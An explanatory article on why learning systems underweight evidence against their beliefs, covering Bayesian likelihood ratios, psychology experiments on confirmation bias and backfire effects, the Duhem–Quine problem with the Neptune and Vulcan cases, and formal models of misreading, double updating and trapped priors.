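# Counterevidence suppression in learning systems: why refuted hypotheses survive, and whether storing contrary evidence helps

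## What is counterevidence suppression?

Counterevidence suppression is the tendency of a learning system, human or artificial, to give data against its current hypothesis less weight than they deserve because it holds that hypothesis. A thread on Google's AI developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, contains a small example. A user shared a security-camera picture with Gemini 2.5, one of Google's language models, and the model replied that the year was wrong. The user played along. By the end of the exchange, the model still gave the date as April 2024 and explained the contrary evidence by saying that the user was somehow sending information from 2025.

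This is one person's account, and the first reply had some basis, since cameras sometimes have badly set clocks. Missing information also explains part of the behavior: another user in the thread got the correct date from the same model through Google's web interface, where it has search tools. The second step is more interesting because the model fitted better evidence into a far less likely explanation that kept the same date.

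"Counterevidence suppression" is a descriptive label that no field uses as a standard term. Psychologists have studied most of what it covers as *confirmation bias*, the tendencies to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in favour of existing beliefs, and as *belief perseverance*, the survival of a belief despite evidence against it. Edwards and Smith (1996) used the narrower term *disconfirmation bias* for their finding that people scrutinise arguments against their beliefs for longer, work harder to refute them, and then judge them weaker. *Counter-Inferential Behavior in Natural and Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Dolgikh, 2025), a conceptual paper, uses *counter-inferential behaviour* for both people and machines. It describes a learner as balancing a reward for keeping its model stable against a reward for keeping it accurate. When the reward for stability outweighs the reward for accuracy,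 the learner avoids, filters or reinterprets new information.

### Measuring the shortfall

A *hypothesis* is a claim or model that a system currently uses to predict or explain its data. *Counterevidence* is an observation that is more probable if the hypothesis is false than if it is true. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* (Blakey, Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that the keys are on the table, looks, and does not find them.

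The *likelihood ratio* measures how much the failed look should count against the hypothesis that the keys are on the table. Suppose a quick glance at a cluttered table misses the keys one time in ten when they are there, and every time when they are somewhere else. The failure is then ten times more probable if the hypothesis is false, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 against it.

Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where 99 to 1 in favour means 99% confidence:

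**odds after = odds before × P(observation | hypothesis true) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis false)**

An observation that counts 4 to 1 against a hypothesis divides the odds by 4. If several observations are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, their ratios multiply.

A system starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a hypothesis, then receives three independent observations that each count 4 to 1 against it. The odds should fall by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, to about 1.55 to 1, or 61% confidence. A second system starts at the same odds but treats each observation as only 2 to 1 against the hypothesis. Its odds fall by a factor of 8, to about 12.4 to 1, which leaves its confidence at about 92.5%.

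| Observations so far | Confidence, each read correctly as 4 to 1 | Confidence, each read as 2 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 96% |
| 3 | 61% | 92.5% |
| 4 | 28% | 86% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 44% |

The gap is hard to see after one observation and very large after four. The second system eventually gives up its hypothesis, but only after seven observations, when four should have been enough. On a logarithmic scale, where ratios add instead of multiplying, it has lost exactly half the weight of the evidence. A system that treated each observation as 1 to 1 would lose all of that weight and never change its confidence, while one that treated counterevidence as support would become more confident in its hypothesis.

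Counterevidence suppression occurs when a belief moves less than the likelihood ratio requires and the size of the shortfall depends on which hypothesis the system holds. The second condition distinguishes suppression from generally slow learning. A system that halves the weight of all evidence, whether for or against its hypothesis, is just learning slowly, and a higher learning rate would fix this. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can give the same observations to a system that starts from the opposite hypothesis and compare how far each system's belief moves.

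A strong prior (the confidence a system has before the new data) is not suppression either. After the same three observations, a correct reasoner who began at even odds would be at 1.5% confidence, while one who began at 99 to 1 would be at 61%. Both have divided their odds by 64, so their final opinions alone don't show whether either of them ignored evidence.

The measure also needs the right ratio to compare against, which can be hard to find because it depends on how the evidence reached the learner. *Biased information as anti-information*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, gives an example. Suppose the arguments for a true claim have an average quality of 1.05 and those for a false claim 0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. An advocate presents four arguments with qualities between 1.07 and 1.10, all above the average for a true claim. If the advocate picked the best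 four out of ten, they count 2.5 to 1 against the claim, because a true claim would probably have supplied better ones. A listener who then moves away from the advocate's position may be updating correctly. If the advocate had only six to pick from, the same four arguments count about 1.3 to 1 in favour.

### Four places to lose contrary evidence

Contrary evidence can drop out at four stages: the system does not seek it, misreads it, underweights it, or does not keep it.

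Failures at the first stage don't show in how the system handles its data, because the contrary evidence never reaches it. In Wason's number task, the classic laboratory case, people test a guessed rule mostly with examples that fit it. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) cites a study of Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election. Among people who read an article from an untrustworthy site that fact-checkers had examined, only 3% also read the fact-check.

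Misreading happens when a system receives an observation but records it as something else. The security-camera picture, for example, was recorded as having a wrong date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar case. Its writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction piece about recent events in AI, and according to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. Some writers use the term "trapped prior" for a belief strong enough to make a system misread every new observation this way.

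In the third case, the system registers the observation correctly but gives it too little influence. Vallée-Tourangeau and Baker (1993), in *Attenuation of Belief Perseverance In a Covariation Judgment Task*, separated registering evidence from acting on it. Twelve students watched invented teams of astronomers and predicted, trial by trial, whether a comet would appear. In the first half, a comet appeared on 10 of the 12 trials when a given team was present. In the second half, it appeared on only 2 of 12. The students rated the teams negatively by the end, so they had noticed the change. Yet when one of the teams was present, they still predicted a comet on more than 75% of the trials.

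Some of that could be ordinary caution, since a student who pooled both halves would have reached even odds only at the end. A comparison within the experiment is better evidence. Another team had an identical record on the trials where it was present, but a rival team was present whenever comets appeared without it. In that case, the same students largely stopped predicting comets from the old team. They had contrary evidence in both cases and acted on it when they had another hypothesis to move to. The experiment had only twelve participants, but it suggests that recognising counterevidence and using it are separate steps.

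Evidence can also change a belief and then lose its effect. Nyhan's example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the country rose right after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012.

Each stage needs its own test and its own remedy.

| Stage | A test that isolates it | A remedy that fits it |
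| --- | --- | --- |
| Not sought | Log which questions, searches or experiments the system chooses | Require some tests that the hypothesis could fail |
| Misread | Ask what the observation was, separately from what it implies | Have someone who does not know the hypothesis record the data |
| Underweighted | Supply observations with a known likelihood ratio and measure the change in belief | Fix the ratio before the result comes in, or supply a rival hypothesis |
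| Not kept | Ask again after a delay | Store the observation and bring it back whenever the claim comes up |

Writing down contrary evidence directly affects the last stage. It doesn't help with evidence that nobody looked for, and it preserves any misreading made before the observation was recorded.

How a refutation is presented also affects whether people learn from it. Blakey and colleagues had 120 students search for a reward in one of two places, following informants of whom one was right only half the time. When they chose wrongly, some students found nothing, while others saw a black X and then the reward appearing in the other place. An empty place already implied that the reward was in the other one, so the explicit feedback added little information. Yet in later trials that set the informants against each other, only the students who had received this feedback consistently preferred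 the reliable one. The other students were failing to use a weak signal, not defending a cherished belief, but their results show that a missing reward is easier to overlook than an explicit sign of error.

### The evidence from people

The best-known experiment on the subject appears in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers chose 48 Stanford undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not, along with criticisms of both. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents rated the pro-deterrence study at −2.1 and the other at −0.3. After reading about both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points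 further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

The design had two weaknesses. The students estimated their own change of mind, and no comparison group read something else. Later researchers who measured attitudes before and after reading mostly failed to find the effect. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization is real but infrequent.

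Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the 1979 death-penalty study with nearly 700 people and added the comparison it lacked, between randomly assigned groups. Participants read a random pair of reports: two for deterrence, two against, one of each, or a pair that included at least one inconclusive report. Among those who read one of each, the original analysis reproduced the 1979 result, in that each camp rated the study that agreed with it more highly and reported moving further towards its own side. But the comparison between random groups showed that both camps moved towards the unwelcome evidence, even though they rated it lower: people who read two reports for deterrence believed in it about one point more, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two against.

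Support for the death penalty itself changed less. It shifted by about 0.7 points among supporters, while neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect on opponents. People can accept a fact and still keep the policy view they had connected to it. This is not necessarily a mistake, because deterrence is only one reason for or against the death penalty.

The stronger claim that corrections make people believe a falsehood more had a similar history. In 2010, Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" in two of five experiments in which students read corrections of politicians' dubious statements. Wood and Porter (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2017) then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. Nyhan has since concluded that backfire is extremely rare in practice and that corrections usually make beliefs modestly more accurate.

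Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested one defence of the older view, that these experiments had missed the beliefs people care about most. They asked participants for their most deeply held positions and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against them. Calm counterarguments produced no polarization and sometimes softened people's views, but vitriolic attacks hardened them. Even this hardening may not always be irrational, since Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence.

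So people usually revise their beliefs in the direction the evidence supports. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether they revise them enough, because nobody knows what likelihood ratio an invented crime study deserves. Tasks in which the experimenter can calculate the correct answer give clearer evidence that people revise too little. Vallée-Tourangeau and Baker cite experiments from 1967 in which people changed their probabilities in the right direction but by much less than Bayes' rule requires, a pattern known as the inertia effect.

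## When is it reasonable to keep a hypothesis that the data contradict?

It can be correct to change one's mind only slightly after a failed prediction, because a prediction almost never follows from a single hypothesis. An astronomer who uses Newton's law of gravity to predict where a planet will be also assumes that their list of the bodies pulling on it and their earlier measurements are correct, and that their telescope works. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, and any of them could be the reason a prediction fails. If a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply a prediction that fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure alone does not show which.

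The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that when a prediction in physics fails, the experiment refutes the whole group of assumptions behind it without showing which one is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives one of his examples. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment showed that light is faster in air, and many physicists took this as the end of the particle theory. Duhem replied that they could have kept the particles and changed their account of how water acts on them.

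In 1951, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all beliefs. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can conclude that the street has none, that this is some other street, or even that they are hallucinating. Philosophers call the claim that a failed prediction doesn't by itself show which assumption to give up the Duhem–Quine thesis. Duhem left that choice to scientists' "good sense", while Quine thought that people in practice make the smallest change they can to their least central beliefs.

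### Neptune and Vulcan

By the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes the explanations they tried. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed observations made before anyone had recognised Uranus as a planet, but new observations soon departed from the tables too. A collision with a comet could have changed the orbit once, but the discrepancy kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a medium that slowed the planet down fitted the data, which covered more than a century. The remaining explanations were an unseen planet or a law of gravity that was different so far from the Sun.

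The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law of gravitation. He assumed that another planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus and calculated where it had to be. His letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846, and that night Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune, a point of light missing from their star chart, about one degree from the predicted position. By the next night it had moved, which confirmed that it was a planet.

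Mercury's orbit posed a similar problem. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) gives the excess as 43 arcseconds per century, about an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and called it Vulcan. Several people believed they had seen it. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of supposed sightings of such bodies crossing the Sun's disc between 1761 and 1865. Le Verrier died still convinced that Vulcan existed, though it did not. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the extra shift without a new planet, so in this case the fault lay in Newton's theory.

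Le Verrier used the same reasoning both times, and his success with Neptune was a good reason to try it again. The form of the reasoning therefore doesn't show whether it is reasonable to keep a hypothesis that the data contradict.

It can be reasonable to keep a hypothesis even if confirming it takes decades. In the early 1930s, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle, the neutrino, because a type of radioactive decay seemed to violate the conservation of angular momentum. Other physicists, including Niels Bohr, considered giving up conservation laws instead. Pauli was right, but experimenters did not detect the neutrino until the 1950s. Lahav and Massimi list dark matter as a similar case that is still undecided. The rotation of spiral galaxies could mean that they contain unseen matter, or that the theory of gravity needs changing.

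### How to divide the blame

Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses probability to work out how much to blame each assumption. Suppose a scientist gives hypothesis H a probability of 0.9 and auxiliary assumption A a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent. An observation then rules out only the combination of H and A, and every other combination predicts it with certainty.

| Combination | Before | After |
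| --- | --- | --- |
| H true, A true | 54% | 0% |
| H true, A false | 36% | 78% |
| H false, A true | 6% | 13% |
| H false, A false | 4% | 9% |

The three surviving combinations had a total probability of 46%, so dividing each by 0.46 gives its new probability. Confidence in H falls from 90% to about 78%, and confidence in A from 60% to about 13%. For independent assumptions, the general formula, which Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, is:

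**P(H after) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(A) × P(H))**

Judged by likelihood ratios, this scientist has not underweighted the evidence. If H is true, the prediction could fail only if A was false, so the observation had a probability of 0.4, compared with 1 if H is false. The observation therefore counts 2.5:1 against H, and the odds on H should fall from 9:1 to 3.6:1, a probability of 78%. The same observation counts 10:1 against A.

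The result depends strongly on how probable the auxiliary was at the start. If A had also started at 90%, both would end at 47%. If A had started at 99%, H would fall to 8% while A stayed at 91%. Gemini 2.5's suggestion that its user was sending information from 2025 is unreasonable for this reason. The suggestion requires giving up the auxiliary that messages do not arrive from the future, which is far more probable than any belief about today's date.

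The predictions of H's rivals also matter. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, 1997) describes an example by the philosopher Jon Dorling with the same starting probabilities. H is Newton's theory, and A is the assumption that tidal friction has no appreciable effect on the Moon's acceleration. Together they gave the wrong value for that acceleration. Dorling supposed that the observed value was 50 times more probable if tidal friction did matter than if it didn't and Newton's theory was false. He was assuming that no plausible rival to Newton's theory gave reason to expect the observed value without tidal friction.

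On these numbers, confidence in Newton's theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%, while confidence in A falls from 60% to 0.3%. The observation counts against Newton's theory by only 1.03 to 1, because it would have been nearly as surprising if the theory were false. By the same reasoning, Mercury's orbit became much stronger evidence against Newton's theory once general relativity correctly predicted the orbit's shift.

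### Fitting in with other beliefs

Scientists sometimes doubt a result before they can name the faulty auxiliary assumption. Justin and Trpin, in *Coherence-Based Evidence Filtering*, compare two results from particle physics. In 2011, an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. This did not fit established theory, and physicists were sceptical. The result turned out to come from faulty equipment. In 2012, physicists readily accepted the discovery of the Higgs boson, which fitted established theory, although its statistical significance was lower than that of the neutrino result.

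The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence describes this kind of judgement. *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) describes ECHO, a computer program that applies the theory. ECHO represents each hypothesis and each observation as a unit in a network, with an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Positive links connect a hypothesis to the observations it explains and to the other hypotheses that help explain them. These links are weaker when an explanation needs many hypotheses, which puts theories with many special assumptions at a disadvantage. Negative links connect propositions that contradict each other or compete to explain the same thing.

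At each step, the program multiplies the activation of every neighbouring unit by the weight of its link and adds up the results to get a net input. It then updates the unit:

- If the net input is positive: **new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old)**
- If the net input is negative: **new activation = old × (1 − decay) + net input × (old + 1)**

The program repeats this until the activations settle. Links work in both directions, so an accepted theory and an observation that contradicts it lower each other's activation.

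Under Thagard's *data priority* principle, an observation has some support of its own, even if no accepted hypothesis explains it. This support comes from a special unit, whose activation is always 1, with a positive link to every observation. Thagard justifies the principle by arguing that, in our experience, observations of certain kinds are very likely to be true.

A small network shows how far the protection goes. Suppose a theory contradicts one observation but is the only explanation for several others. With ECHO's default values (0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay), the activations settle as follows.

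| Other observations that the theory explains | Theory | Contradicted observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.17 |

When five other observations support the theory, it overrides the observation that contradicts it. If the contradicted observation had no link to the special unit, any theory with positive activation would push that observation's activation below zero. Data priority thus makes an observation harder to reject, but not impossible to reject.

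This network contains no reason to doubt the observation, such as a suggestion that an instrument was broken. It would accept or reject the same reading depending on how much else the theory explains. That may be a fair summary of how physicists treated the fast neutrinos, but it leaves out what else must be false and how likely that is, both of which the probability calculation requires.

Coherence still matters for practical reasons. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025) argue in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality* that resisting belief change is a rational compromise between accuracy, coherence and the amount of computation needed, because changing one belief requires changing others connected with it.

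Justin and Trpin used simulations to test whether rejecting incoherent evidence makes beliefs more accurate. Their simulated world had four features: whether it was cloudy, whether it rained, whether a sprinkler was on and whether the grass was wet. Each agent was told which features influenced which, but had to learn the probabilities. Its initial estimates could be off by up to a set maximum, between 0.05 and 0.4, and it then took 100 samples from the world in each of 50 rounds.

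The ordinary agents accepted every new estimate. The filtering agents worked out the most probable state of the world under the new estimate, such as "cloudy, raining, sprinkler off, grass wet". They accepted the estimate only if this state was more coherent than the most probable state under their old beliefs. One of the three coherence measures divides the probability that all four statements are true by the probability they would have if independent. All three measures gave similar results.

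In some simulations, the researchers added noise by randomly changing between 5% and 30% of the data points. When 25% to 30% of the data were changed, filtering improved accuracy even for agents that started with poor estimates. It also helped some agents whose initial beliefs were accurate. With cleaner data, filtering tended to do harm because it made agents slow to learn from good evidence. Part of the benefit came from stopping after 50 rounds, since the filter slowed the effect of the noise but didn't block it.

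In other simulations, some of the samples came from a consistently biased version of the world, such as one presented by a sprinkler factory that wants to play down the role of rain in making grass wet. Filtering reduced accuracy at every setting, most of all for agents with inaccurate initial beliefs. Random errors are rarely coherent, but biased evidence can be more coherent than the truth. Once an agent had accepted the biased picture, it began to reject the accurate samples. In one run, an agent that started close to the truth moved steadily away from it.

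These are simple agents in a world with four features, and Justin and Trpin present the results only as showing what is possible. The comparison also favors filtering, because the ordinary agents took noisy data at face value. An agent that knew the error rate could have weighted each sample properly, and the simulations do not show that filtering would beat such an agent.

### Telling a rescue from suppression

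Probability theory therefore allows some stubbornness, but in Gershman's basic case, contrary evidence always lowers confidence in the hypothesis H at least a little, and lowers confidence in the auxiliary A as well. A researcher who blames a bad result on a faulty thermometer should trust that thermometer less the next day. If the researcher dismisses its unwelcome readings but still accepts its welcome ones, the excuse has protected the hypothesis without reducing trust in the thermometer. An observer can check for this by asking about the auxiliary later, in a case where the hypothesis is not at stake.

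An excuse also has to explain the result. Gershman assumes that whatever replaces A predicts the data almost perfectly, but many excuses are too vague to do that. Suppose a broken instrument would produce the observed reading only one time in ten, while the rivals to H make it certain. The reading then counts 25 to 1 against H, and confidence in H falls from 90% to 26%, compared with 78% in the original example.

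People can also test a specific excuse. Le Verrier used his calculations for Uranus to tell observers where to point a telescope. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme "progressive" when changes to its auxiliary assumptions lead to new predictions that are correct, and "degenerating" when the predictions are false. Karl Popper similarly criticized physicists who tried to save the ether, the supposed medium for light, after experiments failed to detect its expected effects. They proposed electrical effects of exactly the right size to hide it, which Popper said "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

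Vulcan was a fair proposal by this standard, because a planet so close to the Sun should sometimes pass in front of it. For the same reason, each decade without a confirmed sighting should have counted against Vulcan. Astronomers in the 1890s tried changing the law of gravity, but no satisfactory explanation of Mercury's orbit arrived until 1915. Until then, an astronomer could reasonably give up Vulcan, keep using Newton's law, and treat the orbit as unexplained. Inventing a new excuse for every failed search would have been less reasonable, since each separate excuse makes the whole explanation less probable.

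Some auxiliary assumptions can turn contrary evidence into support. Gershman cites a 2014 analysis by Jern and colleagues of the 1979 death-penalty experiment. If supporters of the death penalty suspect that researchers distort their findings, a study that finds evidence against deterrence can strengthen that suspicion, and with it their belief in deterrence. Such updating would follow Bayes' rule, but the suspicion might still be unjustified. The polarization reported in the 1979 experiment disappeared when Guess and Coppock compared random groups.

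Mayo objects to the Bayesian approach mainly because someone can always choose starting probabilities to suit the conclusion. If we swap Dorling's starting probabilities for Newton's theory and the auxiliary hypothesis about tidal friction, the same observation nearly refutes Newton's theory and barely lowers the probability of the auxiliary. The calculation shows what follows from a person's beliefs, but not which assumption is wrong. Mayo also questions the starting probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory, because it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of.

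Gershman answers a similar complaint about Bayesian models in psychology by pointing out that Bayes' rule allows only one result if an experimenter measures people's starting probabilities and likelihoods independently, or sets them in advance. Gershman and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort in which people chose between two mines to find gold. Some participants knew that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold. Others knew that a bandit would sometimes replace the contents with rocks. Only the second group could attribute a bad result to interference instead of the mine itself.

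As the theory predicts, participants learned more from bad results when the tycoon was present than when the bandit was. They also learned more from good results overall, which the tycoon and the bandit do not explain. In 2018, Gershman acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically tested the whole account, with the hypotheses, starting probabilities and likelihoods all established independently.

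This reply works in a laboratory, where the experimenter can say how often the bandit comes. Mayo's own proposal is more useful outside the laboratory. It says that scientists should not use an auxiliary hypothesis to explain away contrary data until the auxiliary has passed a reliable test of its own, and that confidence in the main hypothesis should play no part in that test. A Bayesian can also accept this advice, since a separate test is the best way to find out how probable the auxiliary is.

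Gershman describes a dispute from the 1920s that shows how such a test can work. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson ran similar experiments on whether radioactive bombardment made materials emit charged particles. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a detecting screen, while Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick tested Pettersson's assistants rather than simply calling their laboratory careless. He had them count flashes under conditions in which no particles could have been emitted, and they reported the same rates as before.

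## How can a false hypothesis protect itself from the data?

A false hypothesis can survive an unlimited amount of evidence if believing it changes how a learner interprets the next observation. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) describes this effect with a simple mathematical model. In its example, a teacher with no initial opinion receives a long series of signals about which of two pupils, Marta or Bart, is smarter. If the early signals favour Bart, the teacher begins to mistake some signs of Marta's ability for signs of Bart's.

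In the model, each signal points to the true hypothesis with probability t > 1/2. The teacher always reads a signal correctly if it agrees with their current opinion, but misreads a contradicting signal as support with probability q. They don't know that they misread signals, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals they think they have seen.

Suppose that Marta is smarter but the teacher has come to favour Bart. A signal can then seem to favour Bart in two ways. It may be misleading, which has probability 1 − t, or it may be correct and the teacher may misread it, which has probability t × q:

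**P(signal seems to support the false belief) = (1 − t) + t × q**

All signals have the same strength, so the false belief grows on average when this probability is above one half. Solving for q gives the threshold:

**q > 1 − 1 ÷ (2t)**

If 70% of signals are correct, the threshold is about 0.29, and a teacher who misreads 40% of contrary signals is above it. Suppose 70% of the signals favour Marta and 30% favour Bart. The teacher misreads 40% of Marta's signals, which is 28% of the total, so 58% of all signals seem to favour Bart.

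A belief that grows on average does not always prevail. Rabin and Schrag proved that a learner who starts at even odds has some chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis, however many signals arrive, if the bias is above the threshold, and no chance otherwise. The bias also protects true beliefs. If the teacher had come to favour Marta first, 82% of signals would have seemed to support her.

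The chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis is:

**(1 − t) × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − (1 − t) × f − t × g)**

Here f is the probability that a learner who has just come to favour the false hypothesis will ever return to even odds, and g is the same probability for the true hypothesis. If the share s of signals that seem to support the current belief is above one half, the probability of returning is (1 − s) ÷ s. For the teacher above, f is 0.42 ÷ 0.58, or 0.72, and g is 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or 0.22. The result is 13%.

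| Share of contrary signals misread (q), when 70% of signals are correct | Signals that seem to support a false belief | Chance of ending up certain of the false hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 72% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 30% |

In the last row, the first signal decides everything, and 30% of first signals are misleading.

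Weak evidence makes the problem worse. The threshold is 0.44 when 90% of signals are correct, but only 0.09 when 55% are. In one of Rabin and Schrag's examples, a learner starts out 60% confident in a false hypothesis, receives signals that are correct about 55% of the time, and misreads a third of the contrary ones. It has a 79% chance of becoming certain of the false hypothesis. Without the misreading, it would eventually have learned the truth from the same signals.

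Rabin and Schrag expected similar results if the learner overlooked contrary signals instead of misreading them. The threshold is higher because an overlooked signal doesn't add to the false belief. The same calculation gives 2 − 1 ÷ t, twice the original threshold, or 0.57 when 70% of signals are correct. Underweighting works the same way. With these signals, a learner who gave contrary evidence half its proper weight would still reach the truth, though slowly, but one who gave it less than 43% of that weight might not.

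The model also shows what an observer should conclude from a biased learner's opinion. Suppose that 75% of signals are correct, and that the learner misreads 95% of the signals against its favoured hypothesis as support for it. The learner reports four signals for hypothesis A and three for B, and so believes A at 3 to 1. An observer who knows about the bias should think B more probable, at about 1.6 to 1. A learner who favoured A would have misread most signals for B as support for A, so its reports of B are more informative than its reports of A. With these numbers, such mixed reports occur in a little over half a percent of cases. If the observer knows only which hypothesis the learner favours, that hypothesis is still more likely to be true than false.

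### Counting a belief as evidence for itself

The probability of misreading is an assumption in this model, and it stays the same however confident the learner becomes. Rabin and Schrag do suggest one way misreading could arise. If a student gives an unclear answer in an exam, a teacher can reasonably interpret it in light of what they already know about that student. But if the teacher then treats the resulting grade as new evidence of the student's ability, they mistakenly count their earlier opinion twice, because the grade already reflects it.

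Karl Popper told a story about the same mistake. In 1919, he described a child to the psychologist Alfred Adler whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case with his theory anyway, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler had presumably now added this case to that experience.

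Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model this mistake, which they call "double updating", in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. In the model, some signals clearly favour A or B, while others are ambiguous and carry no information about which is true. The learner interprets each ambiguous signal as favouring whichever hypothesis currently seems more probable, then remembers only the interpretation.

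In their example, A is true and each clear signal favors the hypothesis it supports by 2 to 1. Two learners see the same ten signals in the same order. Three support A, two support B and five are ambiguous. A learner who ignored the ambiguous signals would become slightly more confident in A, but learners who store their interpretations of those signals move in opposite directions.

| Initial confidence in A | Final confidence if the learner sets ambiguous signals aside | Final confidence if the learner stores interpretations |
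| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 40% | 2% |

With enough ambiguous signals, two such learners can diverge permanently, each growing more certain. Machine-learning models can make a similar mistake when they train on labels they generated.

The harm comes from replacing an ambiguous signal in memory with a best guess about what it means. Someone who has to act immediately needs that guess, but a learner who stored the signal as ambiguous could make the same guess and still reach the truth in the end. For learners who can't store ambiguity, Fryer and colleagues describe a remedy in which the learner makes some of the early interpretations at random and only later lets the current belief decide them all. This lowers accuracy somewhat at first, but sufficiently patient learners end up close to the beliefs they would have reached with perfect memory.

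Experiments with people show parts of this loop. In one that Rabin and Schrag describe, Darley and Gross (1983) asked 70 undergraduates to judge a nine-year-old girl's reading level. Some saw her in a well-off suburb and others saw her in a poor part of a city. Students who had only this information placed her at grade level 4.29 if they had seen the suburb and 3.90 if they had seen the poor area. Other students also watched a video, the same for everyone, of her answering questions with mixed success. Their ratings were 4.67 and 3.71, respectively.

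The 1983 experiment is better evidence than the 1979 death-penalty experiment because the researchers supplied the first impression themselves. The two camps in the 1979 experiment may have differed in how they read evidence before they held any view on the death penalty. However, the groups in the 1983 experiment were small, averaging fewer than twenty students each.

In a larger experiment by Fryer and colleagues, more than 600 people online read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. People who started at opposite extremes differed by about 0.8 standard deviations in how they interpreted the same summaries. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but with two topics, many could have done so through random variation in their answers. Opinions overall became significantly more spread out on climate change,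 but not on the death penalty.

*Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence* reports a more direct test. Participants knew that one of two causes had produced an effect more often in the past. They judged which cause had produced it this time, then revised their estimates of how readily each cause produces the effect. They seemed to interpret the evidence using their existing beliefs and then update on that interpretation. Their second error was to treat a probable answer as definite before updating.

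The second error can make contradictory evidence look like support. Suppose one medical test has been right in 9 of 10 past cases and another in 6 of 10, and they now disagree about a patient, with exactly one of them right. The probability that the better test is right is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%. The correct update adds 0.86 of a success to that test's record, giving 9.86 out of 11, and 0.14 to the other's, giving 6.14 out of 11. Estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6% for the better test and from 60% to 55.8% for the other. Someone who simply decides that the better test was right records 10 out of 11 instead, which raises its estimated accuracy to 91% when the disagreement should have lowered it slightly.

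*Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which two cancer tests gave conflicting reports. Many participants raised their estimate for the test with the better record and lowered their estimate for the other. The other common response was to change neither estimate.

### Trapped priors

An extreme case of the same loop is a *trapped prior*, a belief so strong that contrary observations no longer weaken it. In the standard example, someone with a phobia of dogs spends time in a locked room with a calm Rottweiler. Their perception depends on both what the dog does and what they expect, but the expectation dominates, so a playful jump looks like an attack and a whine sounds like a growl. They leave with another terrifying memory of a dog, and their fear grows.

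Proponents use this idea to explain why therapists often treat phobias gradually, starting with pictures of dogs and then a puppy in a cage. Each step is mild enough for the patient to experience it as safe. Proponents also argue that a prior can become trapped without emotion, although strong emotion makes this more likely.

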